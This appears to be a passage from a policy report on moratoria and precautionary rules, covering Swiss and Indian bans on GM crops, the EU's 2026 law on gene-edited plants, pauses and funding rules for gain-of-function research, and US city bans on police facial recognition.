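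The government asked for five years instead of two. The lower house agreed in March 2025 by 153 votes to 42 (bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*, 2025), and the upper house followed in June with no votes against (Swissinfo).

The business federation economiesuisse, in *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025), objected that the moratorium banned a technology without clear scientific proof of harm. This is true, but the same is true of any approval regime. A better objection is that even a company with excellent evidence cannot win approval. The University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* also appeals to evidence, calling for a rethink of the moratorium because of growing evidence that modified plants are no riskier than conventional ones. The campaign group SAG (2025) replies that few existing varieties would suit Swiss farms, and that "guaranteed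 GM-free" labels earn farmers money. If SAG is right about the varieties, the moratorium has cost Switzerland little, which would help explain why renewing it has been easy.

### Bt brinjal in India and Bangladesh

Brinjal, or aubergine, is a staple vegetable in South Asia, and one moth's caterpillars can ruin much of a crop. Many farmers spray insecticide dozens of times a season. The Indian seed company Mahyco put a Bt gene into the plant to kill the caterpillars, and in October 2009 India's regulatory committee cleared the modified plant for sale.

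The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held seven public hearings and in February 2010 imposed a moratorium until independent studies established the crop's safety to the satisfaction of both scientists and the public. He did not say which studies would be enough, who would judge them or by when. Sixteen years later the moratorium is still in force. A company can run a study that meets a published standard, but it cannot tell in advance what will satisfy the public. India had allowed Bt cotton since 2002, and Indians were already eating oil from its seeds when the moratorium began.

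Bangladesh approved brinjal with the same gene in October 2013. Government researchers gave seedlings to 20 farmers in early 2014, and some lost plants to bacterial wilt, a disease the Bt protein does not prevent. By 2018 about 27,000 farmers were growing the crop.

The best evidence on the results comes from a trial that the International Food Policy Research Institute ran with 1,200 Bangladeshi farmers in the 2017–18 season. The institute randomly assigned villages to receive either Bt brinjal or an otherwise similar conventional variety. Farmers with the Bt crop harvested about 50% more and used over a third less pesticide. The trial could not detect slow effects on people who eat the vegetable, and a single season is too short to show whether the moth will become resistant. But it does show that refusing the crop means giving up benefits, and in the break-even formula, what India forgoes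 if the crop is safe includes lower insecticide exposure for its farmers.

### Planting without permission

Farmers in several countries planted modified crops before they were approved. In Brazil a court blocked the approval of herbicide-tolerant soya in 1998, pending a study of its environmental effects. Farmers in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul smuggled seed from Argentina, where it was legal, and within five years most of the state's soya was modified. The government could not destroy a harvest of that size without ruining the growers. In 2003 it let them sell the crop, and in 2005 Congress legalised modified crops under a new biosafety law.

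India had a similar experience with cotton. In 2001 investigators found unapproved Bt cotton growing on thousands of hectares in Gujarat, where bollworms had devastated surrounding fields. The central government ordered it destroyed, but farmers resisted, and officials approved another company's Bt cotton the following March. India has never approved herbicide-tolerant cotton, yet an official committee estimated that it covered about 15% of the cotton area in four major states in 2017–18. In 2019 inspectors also found illegal Bt brinjal in Haryana.

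A halt on modified seeds is hard to enforce because farmers can save and multiply them, modified plants look like any others, and the farmer who breaks the rule benefits directly. Illegal planting has been much rarer in Europe, where the pests that MON 810 controls are a serious problem in only some regions and many buyers refuse modified grain. Where farmers evade a halt, the authorities lose the safeguards that usually come with approval, such as nearby strips of ordinary plants that slow the spread of resistant insects.

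### What the safety reviews found

In 2010 the European Commission published a summary of 130 EU-funded research projects, involving more than 500 research groups over 25 years. The summary concluded that modified organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 studies and found no good evidence that the modified crops then on sale were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones.

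The American committee also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten modified food for 20 years, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten little of it. It found no sign that modified food had raised rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease or allergy. Because the two populations differ in many other ways, this comparison could reveal only a large effect, and the committee acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect.

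In 2012, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published the best-known study to report harm. It reported more tumours in rats that had eaten a herbicide-tolerant maize for two years. Each group had only ten rats of each sex, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway, and the journal retracted the paper in 2013. The EU then paid for larger two-year feeding studies of the same maize, which found no harm.

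The record on farming is more mixed. A 2014 analysis of 147 studies found that modified crops had on average reduced pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22%. But heavy use of a single herbicide on crops that tolerate it has produced weeds that also survive it, and some insects have become resistant to Bt proteins. Most of this damage comes from how farmers use the crops, so a 90-day rat study would not reveal it.

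These reviews did little to change the rules for crops carrying genes from unrelated species. The EU kept its approval system for them, and Switzerland and India kept their moratoria. Opponents also cared about the power of seed companies, the right to choose unmodified food and the survival of small farms. Evidence about toxicity does not address those concerns, so it could not end restrictions that were partly based on them.

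### Europe moves some edited plants out of the regime

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without leaving any foreign gene behind, and laboratories often cannot tell the result from a natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plants still needed approval as genetically modified organisms. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations since the mid-20th century, and the EU exempts the resulting varieties because of their long record of safe use. A plant with one deliberate change therefore faced years of review that a plant with thousands of random mutations did not.

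On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a law that partly reverses this. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028; the old rules continue until then. It covers two methods, targeted mutagenesis (changing the plant's existing DNA at a chosen site) and cisgenesis (adding DNA from plants that breeders could cross with it).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) exempts "category 1" plants, which could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, from the rules on genetically modified organisms. A plant made by targeted mutagenesis qualifies only if each substitution or insertion is at most 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) long, though deletions can be any length. It can have no more than three changes in any stretch of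 DNA that codes for a protein, and no more than 20 in total for each copy of the genome. Bread wheat has six copies, so it could carry up to 120 changes. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide cannot qualify, even if they meet these limits.

The burden of proof stays with the company, but it now has to prove that its plant meets these criteria, and so is equivalent to a conventional one, rather than test whether the plant is safe. To sell the plant, the company applies to EFSA, which has 30 working days to give its view, and the Commission has 30 more to prepare a decision. If the company wants to run a field trial first, a national authority checks the plant and other governments have 20 days to object. A plant that passes this check does not need another before sale. EFSA can judge equivalence from the plant's DNA, which leaves governments much less to argue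 about than a full assessment does.

Plants outside these limits fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and approval, though the requirements are somewhat lighter. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) notes that governments may still forbid farmers to grow category 2 plants. Seed from category 1 plants must carry a label, but food made from the plants need not. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

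Equivalence is a reasonable stand-in for safety because conventional breeding has mostly been safe. There have been exceptions, such as the Lenape, a conventionally bred potato that American officials withdrew in 1970 because it contained high levels of a natural toxin. Editing also lets a breeder make many chosen changes at once, a combination that might take decades of crossing to achieve. In 2020 the Swiss government thought there was too little experience with such combinations for a proper risk analysis. The EU addresses this concern with its cap on the number of changes and with emergency powers to act against a category 1 plant that later proves dangerous. The old rules were also hard to defend on practical grounds, since inspectors cannot enforce a ban on plants that no test can identify.

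In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents complained that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Much of the dispute concerned patents, because a company can patent an edited plant but not one that arose naturally. The law requires applicants to disclose their patents and the Commission to study the patents' effects. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points to a different gap, the lack of any comparable route for edited farm animals and microorganisms.

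Much of the practical detail is still missing. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the rules on how companies must prove equivalence for early 2028, a few months before the law applies. The legislators saw no need to change the old rules for crops with genes from unrelated species.

Switzerland now has to decide whether to follow the EU. Its government has proposed a separate law for plants from new breeding methods, but the industry association scienceindustries argued after the EU vote that the draft was too strict to be useful. SAG, by contrast, worries that the law could undermine the moratorium before it ends in 2030.

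## Research pauses: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function work

Approval rules for drugs and seeds apply before a sale, but a dangerous microbe can escape while scientists are still studying it. Biologists therefore halted some of their own experiments in 1974 and again in 2012, and the US government stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014 and again in 2025. Within two years, safety rules that are still in force replaced the 1974 halt. Officials have rewritten the rules for virus experiments several times since 2012 without settling on a lasting version.

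### From a halt to graded containment

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it in bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape, settle in people and cause cancer.

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the recombinant DNA from spreading. The first kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

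The letter had no legal force, but Berg later wrote that all researchers followed it. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their leaders mostly knew each other and depended on the same funders. They also expected the halt to be short. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should come after the halt.

The participants replaced the halt with graded containment, which set safeguards according to the estimated danger of each experiment. Harmless work could go ahead on an ordinary bench, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and filtered air. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Scientists no longer had to wait for proof that the whole field was safe, but they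 had to use safeguards strict enough for each experiment.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. It set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and made compliance a condition of its grants. Some people outside science were unconvinced, and that July the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month halt on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT, which it later extended. A panel of residents heard evidence for months, and in February 1977 the council let the work go ahead under the guidelines, with some extra safeguards.

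Graded containment also let scientists test the original fear. In a sealed laboratory, NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The mice did not catch the virus. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and in 1982 the FDA approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the guidelines still apply to all recombinant work at an institution that takes NIH money for such research, even projects that NIH does not fund. They sort organisms into four risk groups, and a local biosafety committee reviews experiments. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would extend the rules to all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins.

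The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on accidents, which better laboratories and weaker bacteria could prevent, and left deliberate misuse and the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda. The feared hazard turned out to be much smaller than some had thought. Neither the narrow focus nor the small hazard clearly applies to experiments designed to make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

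### The H5N1 pause

"Gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such research is routine. The policy debate concerns the small part in which scientists make a pathogen more contagious, more deadly or better able to evade immunity.

The debate began in 2011 with two NIH-funded experiments on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 rarely infects people. Since 2003, the World Health Organization has counted 466 deaths among 964 confirmed cases, though mild cases often go unrecorded. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals.

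*Fauci hearing fact-check* (Gounder, 2026) describes how the Rotterdam researchers made three deliberate changes to the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, letting it adapt. It became airborne, and as few as five changes to its proteins may have been enough. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, though high doses placed directly into the windpipe were lethal. Supporters argued that health officials could now watch for those five changes in poultry. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that somebody might copy the method.

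In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals, so that governments and the public could discuss it. Sixty days proved too short for the discussion, the NIH institute that funded much of the work supported an extension, and the pause lasted about a year. The researchers lifted it in January 2013 for countries that had decided on safety conditions. The United States had not yet done so, and American officials issued new rules the next month, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

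Like the 1974 halt, the pause held because the field was small and its funders were watching. But the scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it would end, and the year produced new rules without much new evidence about the risk.

### The 2014 funding pause

In 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. On 17 October, the White House stopped new funding for research that might reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe lung diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the pause was meant to allow time to assess the risks and benefits. It had no expiry date and was to end when the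 government adopted a new policy.

NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Agency heads could grant exceptions, and The Blaze (2017) reported that ten of the 21 projects received one, five for flu and five for MERS. Some MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments. With almost half of the projects exempt, the pause worked more like a rough case-by-case review than a general halt.

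NIH also paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. Its report, finished in 2016, found that most modifications would add little to the danger of the natural viruses, but that a few could add a lot, such as making a coronavirus spread more easily between people. The report mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones and did not try to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic, because data on laboratory accidents were too poor. The data are still poor. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single body tracks such accidents and that many are never reported outside the institution where they happened.

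Estimates of that chance differ enormously. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, calculated in 2014 that one laboratory working for one year on a virulent, transmissible flu virus has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have a total chance of about 1% to 10%. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made the chance negligible. A clean record can't settle the disagreement, because by the 3/n rule, ruling out a risk of 0.01% a year would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without an escape, and the first escape might start a pandemic.

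### Four reviews in seven years

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the day the health department adopted a review system. Under the new system, NIH had to refer a proposal to a department panel if the work was likely to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The panel then considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, experts welcomed the change but said it left open how to publish dangerous findings.

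NIH had referred only four projects to the panel since 2018, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers modified three or dropped parts of them, and the department did not fund the fourth. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year involving the toxins and pathogens on a separate government list of agents open to misuse. Most of these probably involved no enhancement, so the four referrals do not prove that NIH missed many projects it should have referred. However, the panel could review only the projects NIH chose to send.

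In January 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers called the definition too narrow and warned that officials could overlook risky work. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. It covered viruses that could spread uncontrollably, even if they cause only moderate disease, and experiments that weaken people's existing immunity. It also put much more research on dangerous agents under closer oversight.

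### The 2025 suspension and its missed deadline

On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy would have taken effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was ready. It also called for a strategy to govern research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function work, and in June it told grant holders to check their own projects.

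In July NIH suspended 40 projects. Critics of the list included people who had campaigned for the restrictions. According to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public but almost no virus research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed the riskiest experiments, accused the NIH officials responsible for virology of "nullifying" the order by not reporting their projects. Officials may also have read the definition differently.

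The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts until August, said there was no practical reason for the delay. He said officials disagreed about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The order set a deadline for writing the policy but no expiry date for the suspension, so when officials missed their deadline, researchers had to keep waiting. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, official delay had favoured drug makers. An expiry date for the suspension would have put more pressure on officials, but it might also have let dangerous work restart with no rules in place.

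### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2017 and 2024 policies. It drops their lists of agents and defines dangerous work by its possible results. It names seven:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
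- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Creating mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, counts as making an agent more harmful. In every case, the research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or large trade losses.

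| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks or achieves one of the seven results, or has a substantial risk of doing so | Prohibited |
| Could potentially lead to one of the seven results | Allowed only after independent review |
| Takes place in a country of concern, or abroad under an institution or person of concern | Prohibited, whatever the subject |
| Other risky work in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution |

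The boundary between prohibited and reviewable work depends on probability, but the policy gives no figures. Research has the "potential" for one of the results if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". Results that are possible but highly unlikely do not count. The break-even formula suggests that this may exclude too much when the harm is very large. For example, a result with a 1% chance may count as highly unlikely, but that chance may still be too high if the result is a virus that could cause a pandemic.

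Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether the project falls into either gain-of-function category. The institution must certify that the application is accurate, under penalty of law. If the project could have a dangerous result, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee must add a full assessment and a plan to keep the experiment from becoming prohibited research.

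A single new government-wide review body then aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 days for urgent work in a declared emergency or for national security. The agency still makes the final decision. In 2017, reviewers could accept a dangerous experiment if its benefits were large enough. The new body's main job is to confirm that the work stays outside the prohibited category, although according to a footnote, medical benefits should be weighed against the harm. It's unclear how much harm those benefits can justify. The researcher bears the burden of proof, as a drug company does, but has to meet it with a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run.

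Each year, the review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work is not dangerous. A researcher or institution can lose current federal funding, and can be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years, for a false declaration or a failure to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. Anyone whose work turns out to meet the definition of prohibited research must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

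NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) did not end the 2025 suspension, which continues until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review body. The policy allows 90 days for the body and 120 days for the guidance, which put the deadlines in mid-October and mid-November 2026, though another passage allows 180 days for agency guidance. Missing these deadlines, too, would prolong the suspension. Even when it ends, the suspended projects would only become eligible for review, and for those that meet the definition of dangerous research, the moratorium would become a permanent loss of funding.

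### The limits of funding as a lever

A funder can impose conditions without a new law from Congress and enforce them by withholding money. It has much less control over people who don't need the money. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Some federal rules apply there too, such as registration for work with certain listed agents, but the gain-of-function policies have depended on grants.

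Universities can also pay for experiments themselves. In 2022 Boston University scientists combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, the university said the study fell outside the federal rules because it had no federal funding.

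The 2026 policy narrows this gap. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must assess all its life sciences research and report dangerous or potentially dangerous work each year, whoever pays for it. Institutions without such funding are only encouraged to do the same, though officials warn in the policy that failing to do so could affect their chances of federal money later. In a law paper, Bloomfield describes this approach as using NIH's $48 billion annual budget to influence what scientists study "even on their own dime". Officials also acknowledge in the policy that stopping all dangerous work, including private work, would need new legislation. The policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, so a scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer but may not use federal money to build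 it.

Foreign laboratories are harder still to control. Between 2014 and 2019 NIH paid for bat coronavirus research through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology and was responsible for monitoring it. When the institute stopped supplying documents after the pandemic began, NIH had little power to make it resume. Cutting off a foreign laboratory's funding punishes it but also ends the funder's right to ask questions. The Congressional Research Service warns that tighter American rules could push researchers to countries with fewer restrictions.

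Self-classification affects even laboratories that depend on federal money. Some of the Wuhan research put spike proteins from other bat viruses onto a bat virus called WIV1, and NIH decided that this work did not fall under the 2014 pause. Defenders of that decision say WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the change gave it no new ability. Critics say this is the kind of experiment the pause should have stopped. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from a group that campaigns against such research, describes an informal NIH committee that relied on assumptions instead of closer checks. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, but a review process can be weak whether or not the work it allowed caused any harm.

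Researchers now make the initial judgement of whether their work needs review, and their honesty may depend on the audits. Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year in federal grants, and one project worth $200,000 would need review. If the review body audits 25% of negative attestations and spots half of the false ones it audits, a false attestation has a 12.5% chance of costing the laboratory up to $5 million over five years. The expected loss is up to $625,000, far more than the project is worth. If the body audits only 2%, the expected loss falls to at most $50,000, less than the project is worth. The policy sets a maximum audit rate but no minimum.

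### What the rules stop

Most scientists accept that some experiments are too dangerous. Their main complaint about the 2026 policy is that they cannot tell which ones it covers. Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter controls for over a decade, said the result could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology would rather the government invest in safer laboratories and training (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

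The projects suspended in 2025 support part of this complaint. About half of the 40 concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so an escape is unlikely to start a pandemic. But scientists who study new antibiotics often grow resistant bacteria to learn how the drugs fail, and "resistant to treatment" covers that work if taken literally. NIH also suspended some antibody studies that did not use live pathogens. By the break-even formula, these suspensions look like false refusals, because the possible harm was small and the research could have led to better treatment for a disease that kills over a million people a year.

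Supporters reply that the worst experiments could do so much harm that only exceptional benefits would justify them. Ebright has said that such research could cause a pandemic that kills tens of millions. The benefits are also uncertain. Of the eight specialists GAO interviewed, seven agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. One sceptic said that companies develop these in response to threats found in nature, not viruses made in a laboratory. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defends the new review body by arguing that funding agencies should not judge their own work. Officials also point out that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medicines and vaccines.

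These replies are strong for experiments like the H5N1 work but do little to justify stopping tuberculosis research. Agencies could address much of the problem with guidance that names types of work presumed safe. An exclusive list of dangerous pathogens would be clearer, but it would miss some hazards. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, so a list of human pathogens would not have included it, but the same change might make smallpox deadlier. An attestation signed before the experiment would probably have missed the danger too.

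## Bans on use by public bodies: facial recognition

In most of the United States, a police department can start using facial recognition without showing that it works. The software compares a face in a picture with those in a database, usually of police photographs or driving licences. Detectives mostly use it after a crime, to identify people in security camera footage. Some forces also use it live to scan passers-by and alert officers to anyone on a watch list.

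From 2019, some cities reversed this default for their own employees. A trade group counted 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police use of facial recognition (cited in MacMillan 2024, Washington Post).

### What three cities forbade

San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019, with little local opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The city barred its departments from obtaining, keeping or using facial recognition or any information derived from it. Private companies could still use the technology, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019).

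The original wording of San Francisco's ban was so broad that it covered any city-owned phone that unlocks by recognising its user's face. In December, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) allowed departments to own such devices if they needed them for other reasons, could not delete the function and did not use it. The ordinance also narrowed the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", so it is arguable whether the ban covers searches run on another agency's computer.

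Boston followed in June 2020. The Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) records that the city's police did not use facial recognition because they considered it unreliable. They wanted to upgrade a video-search program that included face matching, but said they could switch that function off, so they lost little under the ban.

In September 2020 Portland, Oregon, passed two bans on facial recognition, one for city departments and one for private businesses open to the public, such as shops and hotels. The city code chapter containing the second ban, *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, was still in force in early 2026. It lets anyone harmed by a violation sue the business for actual losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. Neither ban binds state, county or federal agencies.

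The three cities also treat results from outside agencies differently. Boston officials may use a face match as evidence about a specific crime if nobody in city government produced or requested it. San Francisco departments may receive unrequested results but must log them in an annual report. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus* is the strictest, requiring staff who discover that information came from facial recognition to stop using it at once and report the incident to the council within 60 days.

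Residents can enforce all three bans in court. In Boston they can sue immediately, while in San Francisco and Portland they must first give the city 30 days to correct the violation.

### Error rates, arrests and crime

The bans' supporters relied heavily on tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In December 2019 NIST reported results for 189 programs tested on about 18 million photographs. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The gap varied widely between programs, and some of the most accurate programs for searching a database of faces showed little or no gap.

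Overall accuracy has improved quickly. In NIST's tests on police photographs, the share of searches that missed a person who was in the database fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, and the best programs have improved since. False matches have been harder to fix, and NIST's later results still show much higher rates for some groups than for others, even in leading programs.

Part of the problem is that the police choose the threshold, the similarity score two faces need to count as a possible match. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office published tests of the program that British police use to search their national database. At a low threshold, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police chiefs had previously raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but they reversed the change after the share of searches that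 produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14% and forces complained about losing leads.

A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest because the next check often depends on it. A detective may put the lookalike's photograph in a line-up, and a witness may choose it because of the same resemblance that produced the match. In the first known American case, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches. The software had suggested his photograph, and a security contractor who had only seen the shop's video picked it out of a line-up. In 2024 Detroit settled his lawsuit and agreed that its police would no longer make arrests based solely on a facial recognition match.

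MacMillan counted seven wrongful arrests by May 2024, six of them of Black people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had counted more than a dozen by April 2026, according to *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* on the campaign site Ban the Scan. These figures are minimums because investigators seldom mention facial recognition software in their reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. The number of searches is also unknown, so no one can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

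Evidence on crime is also limited. Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University, and colleagues compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that homicide and other violent crime fell after police adopted facial recognition. But police chose when to adopt it, often alongside other new tools and tactics, so the comparison cannot fully isolate its effect. In an earlier study, Johnson's group linked the technology to wider racial disparities in arrests.

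Records from individual cities show, at most, how many arrests the technology led to. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests from the resulting alerts. It reported ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. The figures do not show how many of those arrested the police would have caught anyway, or whether crime fell as a result.

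### Bans that ended

The outcomes have varied widely, even among bans with similar wording.

| Place | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban on city use, 2019 | Lasting, but police broke it at least five times |
| Boston | Ban on city use, 2020 | Lasting |
| Portland, Oregon | Bans on city and business use, 2020 | Lasting |
| Austin, Texas | Ban on city use, 2020 | Evaded with the help of a neighbouring force |
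| New Orleans | Ban on city use, 2020 | Lifted in 2022, and police then evaded the new rules |
| Virginia | Ban on local police use, 2021 | Lifted in 2022 |
| California | Halt on use with officers' cameras, 2020 | Lapsed at the start of 2023 |

New Orleans officials had denied for years that the city's police used facial recognition. In November 2020 the news site The Lens revealed that detectives were sending pictures to the state police and the FBI for matching. The council passed a ban the next month by six votes to one, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*. Some council members described it as a ban until the city had a proper policy, or until the technology became more reliable and less biased, but the ordinance included neither condition.

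The ban ended because killings rose. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that homicide reports in the city were 67% higher over two years than over the previous two, and that developers of the technology had increased their lobbying. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches for 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). The ACLU of Louisiana said that both the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted there was no evidence it would reduce violence.

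In the break-even formula, the rise in killings increased the benefit that members thought they were giving up. The council had learned nothing new about the probability of harm.

Two weeks later the council added safeguards. Members had wanted a judge to approve each search, but the council dropped the requirement because the judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Police had to send each picture to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police also had to report their requests to the council.

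The Virginia General Assembly's *VA HB2031* (2021) barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. The Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022) then authorised police use and set a standard of proof, requiring a program to find the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

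The 98% standard covers only searches for people who are in the database, but the risk of a wrongful arrest depends heavily on what the program does when the suspect is not there. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the suspect is in the database in only 500 of them. A program that just meets the standard finds 490 of those suspects. If it always returns the most similar face, it returns a stranger's face in the other 510 searches. NIST also tests programs on photographs that are often much clearer than a frame from a shop camera. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, criticises the bill for its likely effects on people of colour.

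Virginia's legislators planned to revisit the decision. They gave the new authority an expiry date of 1 July 2026, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *FRT Guide for Agency Reporting Requirements*, and ordered a report on police use by November 2025. Because the expiry date applied to the permission, the police would lose the tool if legislators did nothing. The NIST standard was still in the state code for campus police after the expiry date.

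The expiry date of California's temporary ban favoured the police, because the ban would end unless legislators extended it. From January 2020, officers could not use facial recognition with body cameras or other cameras they carried. San Diego shut down a programme in which some 30 agencies had made more than 65,000 scans between 2016 and 2018. Officials could not identify any arrest or prosecution that had resulted. In 2022 the state Senate rejected a bill to extend the ban, which lapsed on 1 January 2023 although nobody had shown that the technology had become safe or useful.

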